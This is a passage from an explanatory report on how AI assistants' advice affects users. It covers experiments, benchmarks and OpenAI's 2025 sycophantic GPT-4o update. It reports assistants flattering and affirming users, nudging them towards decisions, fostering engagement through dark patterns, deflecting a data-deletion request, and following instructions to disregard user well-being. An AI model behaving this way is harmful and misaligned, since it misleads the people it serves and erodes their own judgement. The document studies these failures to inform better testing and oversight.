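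Their well-being did not improve lastingly. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference was gone by the second survey. Those whose chatbot had personal information did a little better than those whose chatbot had none, but no better than the hobby group. Three weeks may be too short for a career decision to improve anyone's life. Everyone in the trial also talked to a chatbot, so the results can't show how they would have fared without one.

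Maier and colleagues found less influence when they measured behaviour. Their participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person, or getting no advice. The AI advisers shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often than the human advisers, and people found them more convincing, but donations did not differ between the groups. People may already have firm views about giving to charity, whereas many who ask about a career are still undecided.

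Repeated use may shape how people see an assistant more than personalisation does. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a model about relationships every day for five days. Some models remembered the earlier conversations, some had a summary of a survey the person had filled in, and some had neither. How competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly through repeated use. Personalisation affected how people sought advice and what they disclosed, and the two kinds had different effects. Letting users turn memory off would therefore remove only part of what makes an assistant seem authoritative.

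### Agreement in personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues tested how agreement affects people's judgement in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed or criticised their actions.

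People who got the affirming replies were more convinced that they were right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

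Participants rated the affirming model's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. A developer who trains on ratings or return visits would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments compared affirming replies with critical ones and had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from critical replies persuading people that they were wrong. The researchers report that people often read neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to design. Nobody established who was right in the real conflicts, and some participants may not have owed an apology.

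Over time, a sycophantic assistant may also draw people away from advisers who would correct it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI had a weaker preference for asking friends and family over the AI than those who used a neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The difference seemed to come from feeling understood rather than from feeling more certain. So Ana may ask her sister less often even if she doesn't believe the assistant more than before.

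Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), a Korean blog post, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem of their own. One chatbot validated their view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. They felt they had learned more with the challenging one, and wrote longer and more thoughtful messages. The ordinary model affected people much as the validating one did. Lee gives no effect sizes and says the blog writes its posts with AI, so the result needs checking against Hall and Hart's own paper. The experiment measured signs of thought, not whether anyone made a better decision.

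If the result holds, a company that measured engagement by the number of words users write would favour the challenging chatbot, while one that measured it by return visits would probably favour the validating one.

### Medical advice that does not get through

Bean and colleagues show that users can fail to benefit from a well-informed assistant even without flattery. They asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having one of ten medical problems, name the conditions that might explain it, and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

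| | Names a relevant condition | Chooses the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

People without the chatbots did about as well as chatbot users at choosing what to do, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

People often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message described the problem only partly, and the user filled in more later in just 7 of those. As a result, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Users were also poor at picking out the correct suggestions. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. The conditions in users' final answers were correct 39% of the time, hardly better than if they had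 chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

People often dropped correct suggestions, so they were neither treating the assistant as an oracle nor relying on it appropriately. The advice can also vary dangerously. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to the model in very similar words, but one received advice to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Someone who sees only one of those replies can't know that they could have received the other.

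The data come from August to October 2024, and newer models would probably do better on the cases alone, but Bean and colleagues leave open whether that would help real users. A model might fix the first problem by asking about missing symptoms. To fix the second, it would have to say which condition matters most and why.

### Signs of oracle use in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million real conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, using a tool that protects users' privacy. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left Claude to make a value judgement or a decision that depended on the user's values. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Such problems were much more common in conversations about relationships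 and lifestyle than in technical ones.

In some cases, users returned for ready-made romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. The assistant supplied the messages with emojis and instructions on how long to wait before sending them, and users appeared to use them almost word for word. In other cases, the assistant labelled someone "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. Some users later regretted sending messages the assistant had written, and wrote things such as "it wasn't me".

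Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to the average conversation. The researchers also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. Removing engagement from the objective is therefore not enough if the training still relies on immediate approval.

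The figures mostly measure potential for harm, because a conversation doesn't show what the person did next or whether they asked anyone else. They also leave out ordinary oracle use. If Ana believed a wrong notice period and resigned, nothing in the conversation would look severe. The potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had given feedback on, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models, the users or the people giving feedback had changed.

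People may fairly often make major decisions on an assistant's advice. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, 449 of whom had used it for mental health or counselling. Of these, 17.8% said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The survey doesn't show how carefully they had weighed that advice.

### What helps people weigh advice

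Before opening the app, Ana can write down that she is 60% sure, and why. Afterwards she can check whether the conversation gave her new reasons or only more confidence. She should also keep her preferred answer out of the question, since an assistant can't agree with a view it hasn't been given. She should still include the relevant facts, because leaving out facts weakened the advice in Bean and colleagues' experiment. An assistant with memory may already have a record of which way she leans, which is another reason to ask in a conversation without memory.

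An assistant optimised for her goals could build this in by asking what she thinks and how sure she is before it gives a recommendation. Asking takes a minute and may annoy someone who wanted a quick answer. It also tells the assistant her view, so the developer would have to keep the recommendation from shifting towards that view, for example by having the model draft its advice before it sees her answer.

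**Reasons on both sides** give Ana something to weigh. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may be how they made people less willing to apologise. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and others in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was poor, so reasons can help people reject bad advice. But a language model can write a persuasive case for almost anything, and one-sided arguments may make a wrong recommendation more convincing. The assistant should also give Ana the best case for staying, and name a fact that would change its recommendation, such as her partner finding no work in the new city.

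Stated uncertainty helps only if the assistant is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that it answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and that it expresses doubt about 12 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. Half of the doubtful answers are then wrong, compared with 8 of the other 76, or about 11%. If checking an answer takes Ana five minutes, she can check the doubtful ones in two hours and catch 12 of the 20 mistakes. Checking everything would take more than eight hours. If the assistant expressed doubt about all 100 answers, she couldn't use its warnings to decide which ones to check.

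A general warning can leave most people willing to act on a chatbot's advice. Luettgau and colleagues told all their participants to treat the advice with caution, and three quarters of those in the advice groups still followed it. The trial had no unwarned group for comparison, so it can't show whether the warning had any effect.

Other simple measures failed in direct tests. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence on their judgement. In another, a neutral, machine-like tone made no difference. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, a safety-oriented prompt changed neither how often the model produced harmful advice nor how often people followed what it said.

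Telling a model not to reinforce a user's beliefs just to please them may work better. Lee reports that De la Rosa and Madisetti tested such an instruction on eight models in 1,280 simulated conversations with delusional users. The instruction reduced replies that affirmed a delusion by 73.8%, or by 77% when the model also checked its answer before sending it. These results may not carry over to real people seeking advice, because the users were simulated and a delusion is easier to recognise than a doubtful career plan.

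**Sources to check** work best when one fact decides the matter. Ana can't look up how she will feel about the new city, but if the assistant quotes the clause about notice, she can compare it with her contract in seconds. The assistant can also link to the official rule for a tax question or the schedule of fees for an investment. Giving the model access to sources doesn't ensure that users check them. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants who used Command R+, which searched the web before answering, did no better than those who used the other models.

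A referral to a professional needs to be specific to be useful. "See a lawyer" at the end of every reply resembles a general warning. The assistant is more helpful if it says that an employment lawyer should look at Ana's non-compete clause before she signs, and lists the questions to ask. In medicine, the assistant also has to get the urgency right, which Bean and colleagues' participants tended to underestimate whether or not they had a chatbot. Too many referrals would lead people to spend money and time on appointments they didn't need, and to fill places that others did.

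Users often dislike these measures. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated critical replies lower, and Hall and Hart's participants enjoyed the exchange less when they were challenged. *Position* adds that heavy-handed guidance can provoke reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting your choices. An assistant that argued with Ana about every question might therefore push her towards one that agreed with everything. An assistant should save its challenges for decisions that are high-stakes or hard to undo.

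### What too much distrust costs

Advice from an assistant can be better than the help people would otherwise get. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports two studies, with 210 participants in total, in which experts compared language models' answers with the most popular Reddit answers to the same requests for advice. The experts ranked the models' answers higher overall and on effectiveness, warmth and whether they would seek advice there again. They judged single replies, not the results of following them. Still, someone awake with a worry at two in the morning may have no better adviser available. The paper suggests that the assistant should encourage contact with other people where it can.

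Experts can also go wrong by giving good advice too little weight. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI's help than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it.

Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If Ana treats it as an oracle and accepts every answer, she gets 80 right. If she rejects half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones, she gets 72 + 10 = 82. If she rejects 80% of the wrong answers but also 35% of the right ones, she gets 52 + 16 = 68. She does better than accepting everything only if she rejects wrong answers at more than four times the rate she rejects right ones. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, she would have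 to reject them at more than 19 times the rate. As assistants become more accurate, a user's unaided doubts are therefore more likely to make her results worse, and checking against independent evidence becomes more important than general suspicion.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If following wrong advice is four times as bad as rejecting right advice, and the assistant is right 80% of the time, Ana gains if she rejects a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. She can reasonably accept the assistant's figure for the average rent in the new city without checking it. Resigning is much harder to reverse, so she should first read the contract, talk to her partner and ask the assistant for the best case against going.

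## Testing whether personalisation serves the user

Ana can't tell whether the assistant's knowledge of her improved its advice, because she never sees the advice it would have given a stranger. A developer can find out with an A/B test, in which some randomly chosen users get the personalised assistant and others don't. But a developer that compares only usage and ratings can approve a version that serves people worse, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

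### A test in five steps

1. Record the goal. Before the first conversation, ask each user what they want to achieve, by when, and how they will know it has worked. Ana writes that she wants to decide about the job by Friday.
2. Randomise the personalisation. Give each user either the personalised assistant or the same model without memory or a profile, and keep them on that version throughout.
3. Measure completion and time. On the date the user chose, ask whether they have reached the goal and how long it took.
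4. Ask again after days or weeks. Find out whether the user stands by the result and whether it turned out as they expected.
5. Compare the answers with the engagement figures, such as messages, session length and return visits.

People who describe their goal after the trial may adjust it to fit what happened, and the assistant may have changed their goal in the meantime. If Ana records a new deadline during the trial, the researchers can report results for both the original deadline and the new one.

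Evaluators should assign each user to one version of the assistant for the whole test. If they assigned each conversation separately, the assistant could carry what it learned on Monday into a supposedly unpersonalised chat on Tuesday. They should also count everyone they assigned, including people who gave up. Suppose each version has 1,000 users, of whom 500 reach their goal, and personalisation also drives away 200 users who were making no progress. The personalised version's success rate among those who remain is 500 out of 800, or 62.5%, which looks better than the other version's 50% even though it helped no more people.

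A profile can also come with an instruction telling the model to use it. Jain and colleagues suspected that this instruction raised agreement more than the facts in the profile did. Adding a third group of users, whose assistant gets the facts without the instruction, would separate the two effects.

### Reading the results

| Use | Completion | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
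| More | More | The assistant helps, and people find more to do with it | Time spent per completed goal |
| More | Same | It is slower, or people enjoy the conversation | Whether they meant to stay that long |
| More | Less | It distracts people or prolongs the task | Conversations of users who missed their goal |
| Less | More | It gets people to their goal faster | Whether they still stand by the result later |
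| Less | Less | It is worse, and people give up | Why they left and what they used instead |

The later answers can reverse the first impression. Suppose 70% of users decide on time with the personalised assistant and 60% without it. Three months later, 75% of those who decided on time with it are still satisfied with their decisions, compared with 90% of those who did so without it. Then 52.5% of all users with personalisation decided on time and are still satisfied, compared with 54% without. More users decided on time with the personalised assistant, but some of their decisions were probably hasty.

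### How an average hides harm

Suppose personalisation raises users' average score on some outcome scale by about 0.01. Perhaps nearly everyone gained a little. But the same average could arise if 98% of users gained 0.02 and 2% lost 0.50 (illustrative numbers):

0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.0096

In a trial of 10,000 people split evenly between the two versions, the vulnerable 2% would be 200 people, 100 on each version. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, researchers who know who these people are will find a loss among them of about 0.50, with a margin of error of 0.28, which is clear evidence of harm.

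Researchers will usually have only a rough marker of vulnerability, such as a questionnaire on loneliness. Suppose it picks out 10% of users, including all the vulnerable ones. The average loss in that group is only 0.08, and with 500 of the group on each version the margin of error is 0.12, so a loss that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers would need about 44,000 users in the trial for an 80% chance of detecting it. Counting the people who did badly wouldn't help either, because about 16% would score a full point below average with either version.

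The researchers should therefore choose a few subgroups before the trial, such as people who are lonely or distressed, or who say they have trouble stopping. They should also check groups defined by what the assistant has stored about them, since the model that Williams and colleagues trained used such notes to identify a vulnerable 2% of users, and general tests did not reveal this. People who become heavy users during the trial are a poor subgroup. Personalisation may have caused their heavy use, so the heavy users of the two versions may be different kinds of people.

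Checking many subgroups produces false positives. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64%, so a positive result from an unplanned check is a reason to run another trial.

A developer also needs to set a limit on harm in advance, and the wording of that limit can decide whether a version is accepted. With only the rough marker, the likely range for the effect runs from a loss of 0.21 to a gain of 0.04. This version would pass a rule that rejects only when harm is statistically established, but fail one that requires the trial to rule out a loss of more than 0.10. However, with a trial of this size, the stricter rule would usually reject a harmless version too.

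Some harms should not be averaged with benefits. If an assistant encourages someone to injure themselves, better meal plans for other users do not make up for it. A developer should count such cases separately and stop the trial to investigate them.

### Testing long conversations

Some failures appear only after many messages. Suppose an assistant has a 2% chance in each reply of giving in to a user who presses it for a verdict. A test of single replies would find the fault 2% of the time, but the chance that the assistant gives in at least once over 40 replies is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

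MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a case much like Ana's. A model gave a simulated user a balanced way to think about a job offer, but when the user pressed for a definite answer, it told them to turn the offer down. A developer could run the same long conversation with and without Ana's profile, have the user press for an answer at several points, and see whether the profile makes the assistant give in sooner.

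Long tests should also include problems that the user never names. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on tests by Mpathic that used role plays designed by clinicians. The tests for suicide risk used 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest for safety and helpfulness, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. All the models did worse on eating disorders, where users presented the signs as dieting, discipline or fitness. Such tests are especially relevant to an assistant optimised for stated goals, because it could support a goal like "help me stick to my diet" and miss an eating disorder.

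### What current benchmarks measure

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for dark patterns, which are design tricks that influence people against their own intentions. They gave the models 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern, took one reply to each, and had three of the same models judge all the replies. Dark patterns appeared in 48% of cases on average. The rate for "user retention" was 77%, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

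That name is misleading because the judges looked for attempts to build a friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is, and nobody measured whether users stayed or came back. The prompts also invited the behaviour, so the scores don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier.

HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, addresses the conflict between engagement and well-being more directly. It scores 15 models in 800 scenarios against eight principles, including respect for the user's attention and healthy relationships (Rumage, 2025, *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?*). Under ordinary conditions, all 15 behaved acceptably on most criteria. When the testers told the models to disregard the principles, 67% turned to harmful behaviour, according to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok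 4 fails*. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to protect users' well-being.

In one scenario, a simulated user wanted to delete the personal information they had shared with GPT-4o. It answered that the data made their conversations unique and asked what was worrying them. An assistant optimised for the user's goals would have explained how to delete the data.

The instruction to disregard well-being mainly tests whether a model obeys a bad order. That matters when a company builds an app on someone else's model and wants longer sessions. The test is weaker evidence of what the model's own developer rewarded in training.

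ImpactBench has 809 criteria, each with six scenarios. It tested ten models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, in 48,540 simulated multi-turn conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided the undesirable behaviours in only 16.3% of evaluations. They often failed by doing a student's thinking for them, which would serve Tom, the student who wants to learn statistics, badly.

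In emotional conversations, the models avoided soliciting continued engagement only 1.7% of the time. A criterion that almost every conversation fails may be too broad, so this result may be weaker evidence than it appears that current assistants try to prolong conversations. For example, "Do you want to tell me what happened?" solicits another message, but it may also be the right thing to ask someone in distress. MIT Media Lab calls the findings preliminary and is still reviewing several of its definitions.

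### Simulated users and model judges

HumaneBench and ImpactBench both use simulated users. In ImpactBench, a model plays a teenager or an adult with a hidden goal designed to draw out the behaviour being tested. This lets researchers test every model under the same pressure without exposing a real person to harm. But a simulated user can't miss a deadline or regret a decision months later, so these tests can't show whether an invitation to keep talking would have kept a real person in the conversation or harmed them.

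Experts rated 81.4% of a sample of ImpactBench's conversations as realistic and agreed with the judge model's verdict in 80.5% of assessments. When the judge assessed the same conversations three times, it reached the same verdict every time in 82.5% of cases. The outside experts often disagreed among themselves, and on some criteria their agreement was barely above chance. Where experts can't agree on what counts as undermining a user's agency, a judge model's consistency only shows that it keeps applying the same interpretation. Judge models can also favour related models. Kran and colleagues found that Gemini rated Gemini models as less biased towards their own brand than the other two judges did.

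Errors of this size matter most for rare harms. Suppose serious manipulation occurs in 1% of conversations, and a judge catches 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 7% of the others. The judge then flags 7.8% of all conversations, and only about one in nine of these contains serious manipulation. If an update doubles the true rate to 2%, the flagged share rises only to 8.7%. A developer might well mistake that rise for random variation.

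### Benchmarks for over-personalisation

ImpactBench's results describe the models as tested, and its developers note that memory could change the results. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of memory, using 1,700 questions built around the long conversation histories of 20 people. A reply lost points if it brought in irrelevant personal facts, agreed with the user against the evidence, or repeated much the same content for different questions. Memory lowered scores by 26% to 61% across six models and four memory methods.

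GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory on questions unrelated to the user's interests, but 48.2 with the memory system Mem0. Its score for resisting false statements related to the user's profile fell from 81.0 to 44.4. Hu and colleagues traced part of the problem to retrieval, because the memory systems returned facts even when none was relevant. The models then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after allowing for length.

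A model without memory will do well at leaving out irrelevant personal facts, because it has none to include. A developer who relied on OP-Bench alone would therefore switch memory off. Hu and colleagues also tested recall, and different systems did well on each test. With GPT-4o-mini, MemOS scored 77.9 on recall and 41.9 on OP-Bench, while simple retrieval of past text scored 48.7 and 56.0. The fixes they tried mostly raised one score and lowered the other.

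The repetition measure compares replies to related questions and penalises similarity, which makes it doubtful for advice. If Ana asks about rent, removal firms and her notice period, her Friday deadline may belong in all three answers.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests for sycophancy that comes from an agent's memory. It cites earlier tests of how sycophancy develops over several turns. These tests can find faults before a release, but they can't replace a trial with people who have goals of their own.

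### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the best-known trials of delayed outcomes. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

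In the revised version of the paper, none of these randomised conditions had a significant effect on the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in.

This second finding is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Lonely people may use a chatbot more often, and adjusting for how lonely they were at the start removes only part of this problem. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week, for example, may chat more and also finish the month lonelier, even if the chatbot has no effect or helps a little. MIT Media Lab also describes the link with extended daily use as correlational, and adds that people who were more prone to attachment, and those who saw the AI as a friend, were more likely to have negative effects. That is correlational too, but it suggests which subgroups a later trial should specify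 in advance.

To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to change use at random, for example by giving half the participants a daily limit. Suppose the limit cuts use by 10 minutes a day and lowers loneliness by 0.05 points. The estimated effect is then 0.005 points per minute of daily use. The estimate applies to the people whose use the limit changed, and it holds only if the limit affected their loneliness in no other way. If the limit annoyed them or led them to use another chatbot, it would be wrong.

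The lack of significant effects from the randomised conditions doesn't show that they were harmless. With about 327 people in each of the three modes, a simple comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, and it would miss many smaller ones. A vulnerable 2% of the sample would be about 20 people, so harm limited to them could easily go undetected.

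A companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), compared the 31,857 conversations from the trial with participants' own reports of their well-being. Developers could use the same method to compare engagement figures with later outcomes. To test personalisation, they would also have to randomise what the assistant knows about each user and record what that user wanted to achieve.

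### Choosing what to compare the assistant with

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it. That depends on what they would have done instead, as benmtappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*. The essay describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts. Talking to the chatbot or the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, while watching YouTube or sitting alone did not. The experiment did not include time with friends or family, which might have reduced it more.

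In a trial, people with clinical symptoms who used Therabot, a chatbot that experts had tuned for mental health treatment, improved more over four weeks than people on a waiting list. Being on a waiting list may make symptoms worse, so the comparison could overstate the chatbot's benefit. The comparison is still fair for someone whose only alternative is months of waiting, but it doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist.

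A comparison can also make an assistant look more harmful than it is. Cheng and colleagues took their human standard from strangers on the internet, and benmtappin points out that a spouse or close friend may take the user's side more readily than a chatbot does. If Ana's sister wants Ana nearby, the sister's advice about the job may be no more balanced than a sycophantic assistant's.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to switch on personalisation should compare the same assistant with and without it. Ana, who is deciding whether to ask the assistant at all, needs to know how it compares with asking her sister, searching the web or worrying alone. Researchers can test this by including a trial group who use whatever help they normally would, as Bean and colleagues did for medical questions.

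Suppose an evening's advice is worth 7 out of 10 from a good friend, 6 from an assistant and 4 when someone thinks alone. If 30% of conversations with the assistant replace a friend and 70% replace thinking alone, the average user gains:

0.3 × (6 − 7) + 0.7 × (6 − 4) = 1.1

If 80% replace a friend, the average user loses 0.4, even though the assistant's advice is the same. Personalisation may change that share, since people in the three-week trial of sycophantic AI became less inclined to turn to friends and family. Researchers would therefore have to ask participants throughout a trial whom else they had talked to, because an answer from the first day could be out of date by the last.

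## Deciding on release and checking providers from outside

After testing a new version, the provider has to decide whether to release it, and the test results may conflict. The best-documented example is OpenAI's April 2025 release of an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. These included fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

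For example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If the developer takes a weighted average of the two signals, the flattering reply scores higher once the thumbs signal has more than a quarter of the weight. OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of a model and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then A/B tested these on some users, and a version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. In its own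 account, OpenAI says only that the offline tests generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI lists thumbs up and thumbs down among the metrics in such tests, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of feedback. A good result on that metric would mainly have shown that the training had worked.

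The two accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. The Times describes HH as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. OpenAI also concedes that its release process had no test for sycophancy.

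OpenAI released the update anyway, because of the positive signals from users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

One argument for releasing it was that a few employees' sense that a model feels wrong is hard to check, and acting on it would put their taste ahead of the reactions of a much larger group. But waiting a week to investigate would have done little harm, while a mistake would reach hundreds of millions of people. The testers were also the only part of the process that had picked up the fault.

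The public reaction doesn't prove that most users disliked HH. The Times attributes the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical, and most users may have kept enjoying the flattery. If so, OpenAI was right to withdraw a version that did well on the company's own usage figures.

The restored version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its responses as more balanced, but chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was public for only a few days, so it probably can't account for most of the cases, and the cases alone don't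 show what caused each crisis.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said in its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This addresses replies that please people only briefly, but it can also reward replies that make people dependent on the assistant.

In its fuller account, OpenAI said it would change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes letting volunteers try a version before launch. It also committed to block a release over problems in areas such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the doubts about HH could have stopped the release.

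In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said that ChatGPT should help users think through a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer it. The same month, it released GPT-5, which was less validating than its predecessor. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford lab worked with Common Sense Media to compare the two models, told the Times that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable.

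Outsiders could not confirm how OpenAI had changed its training. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, written by former chief technologists of US agencies, noted that the company had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The brief also asked who had approved the update and what score a model needed for release.

### The goal of 5% more daily users

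In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

The Times also quotes OpenAI describing its aim in general terms as "healthy engagement". OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, repeated the company's argument that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. The article doesn't present this as a reply to the 5% goal.

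A company can meet such a goal without harming anyone. On an average day,

daily users = weekly users × (average days of use per week) / 7

If people used ChatGPT on a hypothetical three days a week, raising that to 3.15 would give 5% more daily users without any new users. Each person would open the app on one more day about every seven weeks, perhaps because it had become more useful or more flattering. The memo would be more worrying if teams could meet the goal with either kind of change, and the published reports don't settle whether they could.

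Competitive pressure continued in December, when Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising. The report relied on unnamed sources and another outlet's account of Altman's memo to staff.

### What providers say they optimise for

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) went further than the company's August 2025 statement on time spent, saying, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The pledge doesn't cover return visits, so a company could follow its wording and still train its assistant to bring people back every day.

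The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, prohibits sycophancy. In a post about an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that its models should try to understand users' goals and avoid steering users with an agenda. OpenAI calls the document partly a target and doesn't claim that its models already behave this way. HH broke the rule against sycophancy while it was in force.

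In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic says Claude should not foster excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the value they get and not from compulsion. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it has more force than a marketing statement. But Sharma and colleagues found that training towards good principles can still favour replies that disempower users. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and in it Anthropic calls Claude central to its commercial success.

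Meta and Chai have openly pursued engagement in some products. Their research papers report which signals the companies trained on and which versions they released. An outsider can therefore learn more about the objective from these papers than from OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements of principle.

### How revenue affects the objective

The way a provider makes money gives it reasons to prefer some conversations to others. Suppose again that Ana either sends 60 messages and stays undecided or sends 15 and makes up her mind. The table shows what the provider would earn from her that month, after subtracting computing costs of 0.2 cents per message. The prices are illustrative, except for the subscription, which matches the $8 a month OpenAI charges for its Go plan in the United States.

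| Source of income | 60 messages, undecided | 15 messages, decided |
|---|---|---|
| $8 monthly subscription | $7.88 | $7.97 |
| Usage fee of 1 cent per message | $0.48 | $0.12 |
| 2 cents per advert shown, one after every third reply | $0.28 | $0.07 |
| $4 if she clicks on a removal firm's advert | −$0.12 | $3.97 if she moves and clicks, −$0.03 if she stays |

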